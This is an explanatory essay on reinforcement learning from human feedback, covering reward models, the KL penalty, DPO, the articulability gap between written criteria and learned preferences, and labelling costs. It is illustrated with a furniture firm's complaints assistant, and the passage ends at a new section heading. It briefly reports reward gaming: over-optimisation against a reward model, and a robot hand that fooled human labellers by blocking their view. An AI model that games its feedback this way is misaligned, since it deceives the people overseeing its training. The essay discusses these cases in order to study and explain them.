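# Scaling up human feedback for language models when the wanted behaviour is hard to state

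## How a model learns from human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. A person compares two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model to predict people's preferences, then train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT and then for ChatGPT, both released in 2022, and it remains a standard stage in building AI assistants. Developers use it mainly for hard-to-state behaviour, which people can recognise in examples but cannot fully specify in advance, such as being tactful or giving the right amount of detail.

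Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until it is good at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of documents. The pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush's name and then ran on into fragments about John McCain, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had been trained further, answered in two tidy sentences. This further training is called fine-tuning, and it uses a much smaller and more carefully chosen body of data.

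Suppose a firm that sells furniture by post wants an assistant to answer complaints the way one experienced manager does. When she sees two draft replies to an angry customer, she can always pick the better one. When asked for her rule, she says something like "be warm but don't grovel", which is true but rarely enough to choose between two drafts. One day she prefers the draft that apologises first, the next day the one that opens with the refund, and she is confident both times. Like many people whose skill comes from long practice, she has no rule to give the firm, so it might need to use her judgements instead.

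### Demonstrations, comparisons and ratings

The manager could teach the assistant by writing example replies herself. Each one is called a demonstration, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to make her words more probable, token by token. She could instead choose between two replies to the same complaint, which gives a comparison, also called a preference label. Or she could give each reply a rating, say from 1 to 7. AI companies pay people called labellers to do this work.

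Most training pipelines begin with demonstrations because the model needs some examples of the format before anything else can work, but demonstrations have weaknesses as the only input. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 OpenAI paper, that imitation training does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones. It treats both an invented fact and a different synonym as departures from the human text. Imitation also pushes the model towards every demonstration, including the careless ones.

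Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Scores do seem to carry more information, since a 6 against a 2 shows how large the difference is. But when a program supplied the exact true score, which removed human inconsistency, learning from comparisons still worked much better on simulated robot tasks, probably because the scores varied so much in size that they were harder to predict. On Atari games, neither kind of feedback consistently worked better.

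Comparisons are appealing mostly because raters do not have to write anything or use a scale, but they provide less detail. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, imagines a rater choosing between two answers to a medical question, one cautious and the other shorter but missing an important caveat. Choosing the cautious answer does not show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers the same person would choose. A model has to infer these preferences from many other choices, and it may infer them wrongly where data are sparse.

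### From comparisons to a score

RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on demonstrations. This model is the first version of the policy, which is the usual name for the language model in training, viewed as a rule for producing replies. Developers give it a complaint and sample two replies. Because sampling involves chance, one reply might apologise while the other explains the returns procedure. The manager picks one, and developers add the pair and her choice to a growing collection.

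The next job is to fit a reward model: a model that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, its score. Developers usually make it from a copy of the fine-tuned language model, replacing the last layer, which would normally output probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs the score. To connect scores with choices they use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has some hidden strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r, so that scores can take any value, gives:

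P(A beats B) = e^rA / (e^rA + e^rB)

If reply A scores 1 and reply B scores 0, the formula gives 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 73%. A 2-point lead for A gives 88%, a 3-point lead gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. In chess, a gap in Elo rating predicts the chance of winning in the same way.

Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters until these probabilities agree with the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the reply the manager chose. This penalty is 0.13 if the model scored her choice 2 points above the other reply, and 2.13 if it scored her choice 2 points below. Training reduces the average penalty over all comparisons, so confident mistakes change the parameters most.

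The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every reply to one complaint changes no prediction. Zhao concludes that a raw score is not an absolute measure of quality. A reply to a late-delivery complaint that scores 3.2 is not necessarily better than a reply about a broken table that scores 1.1, because the comparisons never included that pair.

The formula also unrealistically assumes that errors die away as the gap between two replies widens, but a tired person occasionally clicks the wrong button on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap. The formula can work even if the manager has no numerical score in mind. Lambert describes it as a useful approximation that often works well, which seems right.

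### Training the policy without drifting too far

Once the reward model exists, it can score any number of replies without further input from the manager. The policy receives a complaint and produces a reply, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Early projects mostly used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Reinforcement learning is used because the policy produces its reply by sampling discrete words, and backpropagation, the usual way to calculate how a neural network's parameters should change, cannot pass directly through that sampling step.

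The danger is that the reward model is reliable only on replies that resemble those in its comparisons. To test how much this matters, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one reward model, some lightly and some hard, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, the predicted quality stayed high but the labellers' approval fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This is called over-optimisation, which means training so hard on a stand-in for human judgement that its score rises while real approval falls.

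For that reason the quantity that developers maximise includes a charge for drifting from the starting point. On average over prompts x and replies y that the policy produces, they maximise:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the reply's probability under the current policy, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the starting model. If a reply has become ten times as likely as it was under the starting model, the penalty is 2.3β. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and many papers call the whole term the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps replies close to those the reward model was trained on.

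The number β controls how strongly training penalises drift from the starting model. Under the best possible policy, each reply's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes a brusque reply 90% of the time and a reply in the manager's style 10% of the time, and the reward model scores hers 2 points higher. Her style rises to 23% of replies with β at 2, 45% with β at 1, and 86% with β at 0.5. Demonstrations come first because a reply that the starting model would almost never write needs a very high score to become common.

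*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. The exact formula that gives the best policy from the scores can be rearranged to give the scores from the policy. A reply's score is then β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) plus a constant that is the same for every reply to that prompt, and the constant cancels when two of those replies are compared. Developers can therefore put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the policy directly to predict people's choices.

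Each DPO update makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the biggest steps on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. On a summarisation task, Rafailov and colleagues found that people chose the DPO summary over the PPO one 58% of the time. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by later standards. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning has continued to do better despite being much harder to run, but adds that its advantage is hard to quantify. The choice makes a limited difference to the furniture firm, because DPO saves computing and engineering but still needs comparisons from the manager, as RLHF does.

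### Where the method came from

Reinforcement learning had its early successes on problems that came with a score, such as video games. Christiano and colleagues (2017) noted that many tasks have no score. To train a robot to scramble an egg, someone would have to define "well scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the function but isn't what the person wanted. Researchers had already trained simple agents on human scores and rankings. Christiano and colleagues aimed to reduce the human time this required enough to make it practical for large neural networks, on tasks where a person can recognise the wanted behaviour but perhaps not demonstrate it.

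A person watched two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, while the reward model and the agent trained in parallel. In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. The researchers saw no clear way to write a reward function for a backflip by hand. They made the 900 judgements themselves, so the result shows what the method can do when the judges know exactly what they want.

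For tasks where a true score existed for checking, contractors did most of the judging after reading one or two sentences of instructions. On the simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the real score. Human choices were at worst about half as efficient as choices computed from that score. The Atari results were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned something on most games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

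The paper's experiment on when to collect comparisons matters more for language models than the backflip does. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the agent performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The early comparisons covered only the clumsy play of an untrained agent, so as the agent changed, it reached situations that nobody had judged.

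Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarising Reddit posts, a language task where quality is similarly hard to define, and collected 64,832 comparisons. Labellers preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time. The models also wrote good summaries of news articles with no training on news.

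Two years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, widened the target from one task to almost anything a customer might type. Their aim was a model that acts on the user's intentions, both explicit ones, such as following an instruction, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding bias or harm. Users rarely write the implicit ones down. The resulting model was InstructGPT, and its three stages became the template that others copied:

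- About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts with these replies.
- Contractors ranked several replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings.
- The team trained the policy against the reward model on about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels at all.

Asking contractors to rank replies produced more comparisons per sitting. A contractor who ranks four replies has implicitly made 6 comparisons, and one who ranks nine has made 36, so 33,000 prompts yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. These pairs are worth less than the same number of separate judgements. Ouyang and colleagues found the pairs from one ranking so closely related that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so they had to treat each ranking as one unit.

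Labellers preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, which suggests the training was worth the effort. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The method can also pass on the labellers' habits. The team had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and suspected this was partly why the model sometimes hedged on simple questions that had one fairly clear answer.

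RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert divides fine-tuning into training on demonstrations, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Much of the recent progress has come from verifiable rewards, but they only work when there is something to check the answer against. No program can mark a reply to an angry customer as correct, so preference training is still used for tasks like that. Preference training has also grown. The published recipe for Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs, though not all such pairs have to come from people.

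### Why the labelling keeps growing

Training a model to do a backflip took an hour of human judging, but training one to write summaries took thousands of labeller hours for that task alone. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

New tasks require more human judgements, because choices between summaries provide little information about how to answer a complaint. New versions of the model also require more because, as in Pong, a changed policy produces replies unlike those that people judged before. Ouyang and colleagues describe a cycle of collecting fresh comparisons on the current best policy, refitting the reward model and training again, which can continue indefinitely. Serving different kinds of user requires still more judgements. The InstructGPT contractors were mainly English speakers,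 and the team acknowledged that they did not represent everyone the models affect.

Some of what a model learns from human feedback carries over to tasks it has rarely been trained on. InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues thought this important because having people supervise a model on every task would be prohibitively expensive.

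A rough estimate for the furniture firm, also using invented numbers, shows how the work grows. If the manager needs two minutes per comparison and late deliveries need 5,000 comparisons, that is 167 hours, about a month of her time. The firm also handles warranty claims and billing disputes, changes its underlying model twice a year, and has trade customers who expect a different tone from private ones. Three subjects, two models and two customer groups make twelve sets of comparisons. If she had to collect every set from scratch, they would take 2,000 hours, more than she works in a year. Some of her earlier choices will surely still be useful, but she would have to make more comparisons to find out how many.

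## Finding out how much of the wanted behaviour can be written down

Written instructions take far less work to produce than comparisons. If the furniture firm could describe most of its manager's taste in two pages, giving the assistant those pages would save her most of the 2,000 hours. Her rule about being warm without grovelling settles few cases, but nobody has yet worked with her to improve it. Before the firm collects judgements on a large scale, it should find out how much of what she wants could be written down but hasn't been.

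### Why people leave things unsaid

Written guidance often omits a case because nobody foresaw it. For example, a customer asks to cancel her order for a bed for her husband, who has since died, but the firm's guidance on cancellations covers only faults and changes of mind. Once the case has come up, the manager can write a rule for it in a minute.

Other rules depend on context. People can write them down, but the rules need more and more exceptions. The manager likes a first reply to open with an apology, but by the fourth message another apology makes things worse. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found many conditions like this in the answers that 1,500 people in 75 countries gave to an open survey question about how an AI model should behave. One respondent wrote that it "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked".

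People form some criteria only while looking at outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for developers who need automatic checks on a language model's outputs. A model suggests criteria, the developer edits them and gives sample outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those grades. The nine practitioners who tried it needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading changed their criteria, and they went back and changed earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift, and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before judging some outputs. Nine people are too few to show how common the problem is, but the finding is plausible. The manager, for example, may not know that she dislikes exclamation marks in refund letters until the assistant uses one.

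Different people also want different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 49% of survey respondents asked for truthfulness and that fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. Those who wanted truth meant different things by it: some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of the question, and some wanted facts that others find unpopular. About 15% mentioned how human the model should seem, and of those 57% wanted a human-like manner while 33% rejected it. The answers were quick and about 40 words long, so people may have left out values that matter to them. Two people coding the same answers also agreed only moderately. The split over human-likeness is harder to explain away, because both sides raised the subject unprompted, and no single rule about warmth can satisfy both.

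Finally, the skill may be tacit. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes somatic tacit knowledge, which people acquire through their bodies, from collective tacit knowledge, which they acquire by taking part in a group. Collins and Martin Kusch illustrate the collective kind with writing a genuine love letter. Any fixed recipe for one soon fails because people keep changing what counts as genuine. Similarly, customer service phrases like "we value your feedback" stopped sounding sincere once they became common. More rules do not always help. American food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time, and reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement.

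The firm should treat these causes differently. The manager needs to write more to cover unforeseen cases and exceptions, and if her criteria drift, she should look at plenty of replies before she writes. If two managers disagree, someone has to decide whose taste the assistant will follow. The firm has to rely on examples only for tacit skill, and it is hard to tell from the outside how much of her skill is tacit.

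### Measuring the gap

One way to find out is to compare how well the best written criteria predict people's preferences with how well a model trained directly on those preferences does. The trained model's advantage is called the articulability gap. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured it on a far larger scale than anyone had before. Their dataset has 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts, arranged into 42 prediction tasks in seven domains: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. People had already made these judgements in ordinary life, for example by accepting a paper, putting a story on a homepage or upvoting a joke. The total of 317 million is a little misleading, since more than nine tenths of it is reactions to news tweets and upvotes on jokes, and the measured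 gaps come from 28 tasks.

For each task the researchers built three predictors, each with access to everything the previous one had:

- The first uses only programs. For a proposed code change, a program can count the tests that used to pass and now fail.
- The second adds rubrics, which are lists of criteria in words. A judge model, meaning a language model that scores texts, marks each text against each criterion, and a further model learns how much weight each mark deserves. One criterion for stories was whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages.
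- The third, the full model, is a language model with 8 billion parameters that the researchers trained on the texts and the human verdicts, adding the criterion scores where they helped.

They scored each predictor by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a text people preferred above one they did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is therefore:

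share captured = (AUC of criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on short stories, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the criteria captured 57% of the full model's gain (0.165 out of 0.292). One story the criteria misjudged, which readers liked, opens with tall, pale creatures wearing dark smiles. The full model gave it an 81% chance of being a preferred story, while the criteria gave it only 18%.

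A gap like this means little if the criteria are poor, so the researchers spent most of their effort finding good ones. They combined several automatic methods, such as showing a language model texts with their verdicts, asking what separates the winners from the losers, and repeating this on the cases it got wrong. They also rewrote the judge models' instructions and tried other judge models, including larger ones. Better instructions raised the criteria's AUC only for peer review, by at most 0.05.

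To allow for criteria the search had missed, they borrowed a method from ecology. If most of the animals in a trap belong to species the ecologist has already recorded, few species remain to be found. Similarly, if a fraction μ of the criteria proposed in the last round are new, and searching has improved the score by G so far, further searching could add an estimated maximum of G × μ / (1 − μ). For joke upvotes, 40% of the last round's proposals were new and searching had added 0.028, so the estimated maximum was about 0.019.

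This estimate turned out to be shaky. The researchers tested it by pretending to stop their searches early, at 30 points, and checking whether later gains stayed within the limit. According to the detailed results, the gains stayed within it at 18 of the 30 points, although the main text says they did at all 30. Half of the failures came at points where searching had not yet improved anything, which makes the limit zero by construction. Running other published search methods on 13 of the tasks was a more telling check. Before that, the criteria missed 38% of the predictable preference on average. With the other methods' criteria added, plus the allowance for undiscovered ones, they missed 21%. So the first search had probably overlooked nearly half of what had looked impossible to state.

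### Which preferences resist writing

In coding, mathematics, law and journalism, the criteria typically captured 85% or more of the predictable preference. Academic papers and fiction had the largest gaps. These are the AUC scores for one task from each domain, before the extra search methods:

| Human verdict | Programs | Programs and rubrics | Full model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
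| Editor puts a news story on the homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |
| Asker accepts a programming answer | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Agency responds to a public comment on a rule | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Readers upvote a joke | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Readers upvote a mathematics answer | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Researchers cite a paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
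| Readers upvote a short story | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

Written criteria capture preferences about humour surprisingly well. The paper's introduction lists humour among the less articulable domains and then calls it highly articulable, but the results tables support the second description. Across the five humour tasks with a full model, written criteria captured a median of 85% of the predictable preference, and programs only 30%. The share captured by written criteria ranged from about 68% to 96% across the humour tasks. A judge model can recognise misdirection in a joke if someone names it, but nobody has written a program that does so reliably.

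The gap also varied with the type of judge. The median gap in AUC was 0.047 where a crowd voted, 0.044 where a gatekeeper accepted or rejected each text, and 0.022 where experts picked a few winners from a pool. Spangher and colleagues also found larger gaps where more people took part in each judgement, which fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. The fit is loose, though, because properties of the deciding process explained only about 15% of the variation between tasks. Expert picks were also hard for any of the models to predict, which leaves less room for a gap.

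A different pattern may be more useful to the furniture firm. The gap averaged 30% for texts that people judge for their own sake, such as papers and stories, and 13% for texts that respond to a posed problem. The same contrast appeared within programming, where the gap was 28% for proposed changes to a codebase but 8% to 12% for answers to a stated question. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested. A reply to a complaint seems more like an answer than a story, which gives the firm some reason to try writing down what it wants first.

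### How far to trust the gap

Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that a large gap does not prove that people are using tacit knowledge. They define the gap as what the full model learned from the verdicts that the criteria did not capture. They ruled out many other explanations, but they do not claim to have shown tacit knowledge as a person holds it, or to have separated Collins's two kinds. The criteria came from an automatic search, not from experts in the fields, and a good editor might well write better ones.

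Several of the researchers' own checks suggest more ordinary explanations for part of the gap. Stories posted early on Reddit get more upvotes, and timing alone predicted upvotes better than the full model. When the researchers compared only stories posted at a similar point in the order, the gap shrank by about 30%. They also had a language model describe each story in about 60 words, without being shown the verdicts, and trained a new model on the descriptions instead of the stories. The new model recovered 77% of the full model's advantage over the criteria. Apparently, most of what the criteria missed can be described for a particular story, even though no one had managed to turn it into a general rule.

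Disagreement between groups can also look like tacit taste. Moderators on nine Reddit forums remove posts for reasons that differ from forum to forum. On four forums for longer posts, one set of weights for all the criteria gave an AUC of 0.606, against 0.889 for the full model. Letting each forum weight the same criteria in its own way raised the AUC to between 0.696 and 0.837, which closed most of the gap. Those moderators could have stated their rules, but the rules differed between forums. Separate weights for each group failed on eight other tasks, including story upvotes and paper acceptance, so differences between groups cannot be the whole explanation.

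A substantial gap remains on stories and papers. The simplest explanation is that people in these fields share standards that are hard to turn into general criteria. For someone training a model, how many of these standards there are matters more than whether to call them tacit knowledge.

### What is lost when written criteria do the choosing

Besides the gap in AUC, Spangher and colleagues measured how often each model picked the text that people had chosen from a set, such as several answers to one mathematics question. Over 992 such questions, the model using only the criteria picked the answer that the asker had accepted 50% of the time, and the full model did so 57% of the time. For story upvotes the figures were 67% and 73%. Across tasks, the loss in accuracy from relying on criteria did not closely follow the size of the AUC gap, because it also depends on how close the candidates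 are. The loss was greater for accepted answers than for votes on answers, even though the AUC gap was smaller.

Their other, more ambitious claim is that selecting texts for the criteria people have stated may lose the preferences they have not stated. This resembles over-optimisation, with the written criteria standing in for what people want. To test this, they had language models write many candidate stories, jokes and mathematics answers, then checked how each predictor ranked the other's favourite. The two disagreed in recognisable ways. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria favoured a scene between master and apprentice that was half dialogue, with plenty of escalation and a payoff. The full model favoured a first-person confession with no dialogue.

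The results only weakly support the claim. On average, the text ranked highest by the full model stood at the 71st percentile when ranked by the criteria, and the text ranked highest by the criteria stood at the 69th percentile when ranked by the full model. The main text gives these figures as roughly 0.7 and 0.6, which makes the difference look much larger than it was. For mathematics answers, the difference was slightly reversed. No people judged these generated texts, and nobody trained a model on the criteria to see whether its writing deteriorated. Training hard on stated criteria, as developers do when they use a rubric as the reward, would plausibly weaken unstated qualities such as rhythm and voice, but this experiment does not establish that.

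### Asking people for their reasons

The obvious way to find the criteria is to ask the manager why she prefers one reply, perhaps in an interview, but psychologists have long doubted that people can report such reasons accurately. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who only rated the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking. Among students who first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam, the correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler's explanation was that people choose reasons that are easy to put into words, then adjust their preferences to match. The exact size of the effect deserves little weight, because this was a small experiment on students and it is debatable whether experts should decide which jams students ought to like.

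Experts have similar trouble. In the research that Spangher and colleagues review, academic assessors judged work as a whole and then used explicit criteria to justify the judgement, and expert forecasters had poor insight into which cues they relied on. An experienced manager is probably no different, and may sincerely say she chose a reply for its clarity when she chose it for its length.

Choices can also mislead. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations from the same project as their survey and found 12 responses that made factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Two cases prove little, but they show why a model that predicts choices better is not always a better guide to what people want. Someone who asks for the truth and then picks a fluent falsehood would probably want their stated criterion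 to take priority over their choice.

The firm's manager should make her choices first, without explaining them, and write her criteria afterwards. That way she isn't under pressure to make choices that sound reasonable, and she will have seen enough replies for her criteria to settle before she writes them down.

### A test for the complaints assistant

With invented numbers, the test could go like this:

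1. The manager compares 1,200 pairs of replies to real complaints. At two minutes each, this takes 40 hours.
2. The firm sets aside 400 pairs for testing and keeps all pairs from the same complaint on the same side of the split. Otherwise a model could do well by remembering the complaint.
3. The manager rereads some of the other 800 pairs and writes her criteria, such as "names the actual problem in the first two sentences" and "offers a date, not a promise to look into it".
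4. A judge model marks every reply on every criterion. A simple statistical model learns the weights from the 800 pairs and predicts her choices on the 400.
5. The firm trains a reward model on the same 800 pairs and has it predict the same 400 choices.

Half of the test pairs are about late deliveries and half about disputed refunds. Guessing would get 50% right, so the formula for the share captured works here too.

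| Test pairs | Written criteria | Model trained on her choices | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late deliveries (200) | 75% | 76% | 96% |
| Disputed refunds (200) | 61% | 72% | 50% |
| All (400) | 68% | 74% | 75% |

The separate results for late deliveries and refunds are more useful than the overall figure. For late deliveries, the firm should put the criteria into the assistant's instructions and do nothing more, at least for now. The manager should spend her time on refunds, because her criteria there leave out half of what a model can learn from her choices.

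The firm should also check that the difference isn't just luck. The two predictors gave different answers on 80 of the 400 pairs, and the trained model was right on 52 of those and the criteria on 28. The trained model's overall advantage is therefore 6 points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 10. For refunds alone, the advantage is 11 points, with a plausible range of 4 to 18. With only 100 test pairs, the firm could hardly have distinguished the overall advantage from zero.

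A small gap between the trained model and the criteria is less reliable than a large one, because the model may not have had enough data to learn what the criteria leave out. On two tasks about which answers won a bounty, Spangher and colleagues found no clear advantage for the full model over the criteria and known side-effects when they trained it on an eighth of the data. When they used all the data, the full model had a small but clear advantage. The firm can check for this by training on 200, 400 and then 800 pairs. If accuracy on refunds goes from 60% to 67% to 72% while the criteria stay near 61%, the true gap is probably larger than 11 points. If accuracy on late deliveries has levelled off at 76%, the firm can rely on rules there more confidently.

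Before paying for thousands of refund comparisons, the manager should spend a day studying pairs that the criteria got wrong and trying to write better criteria. She should test the new criteria on fresh pairs, because explaining a mistake after seeing it is much easier than finding a rule that prevents the next one. For each of several tasks, Spangher and colleagues had a language model write 16 or 17 new criteria from texts that the old criteria had misjudged. These helped no more than criteria written from randomly selected texts.

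Both predictors might also do badly, scoring, say, 55% and 56%. The small gap between them would then be no guide to whether the firm should write rules. To find out why the scores are low, the manager can judge 100 of the early pairs again. If she repeats 85% of her choices, and her inconsistency comes from occasional random slips, a perfect model of her settled view would match about 92% of them. A score of 55% would then mean that the models are missing something, perhaps the customer's order history, which only she can see. If she repeats only 60%, the problem is her inconsistency, and collecting more of her judgements will not help much until she has settled her view. A second manager should judge the same 100 pairs. If each manager is consistent but they often disagree, the firm needs to choose a refund policy before it collects anything.

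Some rules belong in the instructions whatever the test finds. For example, the assistant must not promise money the firm does not owe or invent a delivery date, even if the manager sometimes prefers such a reply when reading quickly.

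## Collecting human judgements and budgeting for them

The furniture firm needs human judgements mainly for refunds, where the manager's written criteria fell short. To collect more refund comparisons, the firm has to decide who judges, what they see, what question they answer, how much guidance they get, and how often to collect new ones as the assistant changes.

### Who judges

The manager is the obvious judge because the firm wants the assistant to copy her taste. Apart from slips, her choices are correct by definition. But she also runs a department, so she has limited time for judging.

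Crowd workers, who do short tasks through an online platform, are much easier to find. They can spot faults that any careful reader would notice, such as a reply that ignores the question. Experts cost more, and AI companies hire them where a layperson cannot tell a good answer from one that only sounds good. A consumer lawyer would notice a refund reply that misstates the customer's legal rights, which the manager might miss.

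People also miss many errors when they have plenty of time to check. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries with no time limit overlooked more than half of the critical errors.

The choice of judges also shapes the result. As Casper and colleagues point out, OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labellers partly because they agreed with the researchers' judgements, and roughly half of them were Filipino or Bangladeshi. For a general chatbot, such screening can unintentionally build in the researchers' views. But it is right for the furniture firm, which can give each candidate 100 pairs that the manager has already judged and keep the people who choose as she does.

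### What the judges see and answer

Labellers can only reward what they can see. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand trained with feedback from people who watched it in flat images. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the object and the viewer, which looked the same on screen. Similarly, labellers who can't see the payment record may reward a reply that says "your refund went out on Tuesday" when it didn't. The firm should show labellers the order history, its refund policy and the earlier messages. Reading these takes time, so the same money buys fewer judgements.

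Comparisons are still the sensible default, because people compare replies more consistently than they score them. An "about equal" button helps, since without it labellers have to invent a preference when two replies seem equally good. A separate box for marking false statements keeps a fluent but false reply from winning unnoticed. Ratings are useful when the firm needs to know whether a reply is good enough to send, because a comparison only shows which reply is better, and both may be terrible.

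Instructions to labellers range from a sentence or two, as in the early robot experiments, to long lists of criteria. Detailed instructions probably make labellers agree more, but some of that agreement comes from obeying the instructions. If the guide requires the refund date in the first sentence, labellers will choose accordingly, and the firm will have paid for thousands of examples of a rule it had already written. Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how the wording of instructions changes the result. The firm could write down the facts, the policy and how to treat ties, then show labellers 20 of the manager's choices without explaining them.

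The firm also needs to reserve money for later comparisons, because old ones become less useful as training changes the model's behaviour, as happened in the Pong experiment. To check for this, the manager can judge 100 pairs of replies from the current assistant. If the reward model predicts those choices much less accurately than it predicted her earlier ones, the firm needs new comparisons. A new refund policy would also make some old choices wrong immediately.

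### What labelling costs

*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, AITraining.jobs' listing of vacancies from dozens of platforms, showed median pay of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with most rates between $35 and $150. For specialists, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for this kind of work.

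Pay depends almost as much on the platform as on the profession. For jobs open to people in the United States, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows that the best-paying platform typically offers 4.35 times as much as the worst for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, the median was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. These categories are broad, so part of the gap must come from differences between the jobs. The figures are advertised wages, and a customer also pays the platform's margin.

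The workforce is large, though it is hard to say how large. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the labelling company Mercor, claims more than five million experts in its network in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), which announces a $20 billion valuation. Only about 30,000 of Mercor's professionals work in a given week, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* repeats a Bloomberg figure of more than $2 million a day in payments to Mercor's contractors. Together, the last two figures suggest around $470 per active person per week, or about nine hours' work at $50 an hour. This estimate is rough because the figures may come from different months, but most people seem to work part-time.

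The work is also insecure. The 凤凰网 feature describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for judging them. Each task took hours. Mercor suspended the project two days after she started, then cancelled it. It then offered her work judging real users' chatbot conversations, with a training call at 6:30 on a Sunday evening. Having just lost one job without warning, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Judgements made late on a Sunday night by someone afraid of losing the work are unlikely to be her best. Casper and colleagues note that paying per item adds to the problem by rewarding people for cutting corners.

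### Contractors reading real conversations

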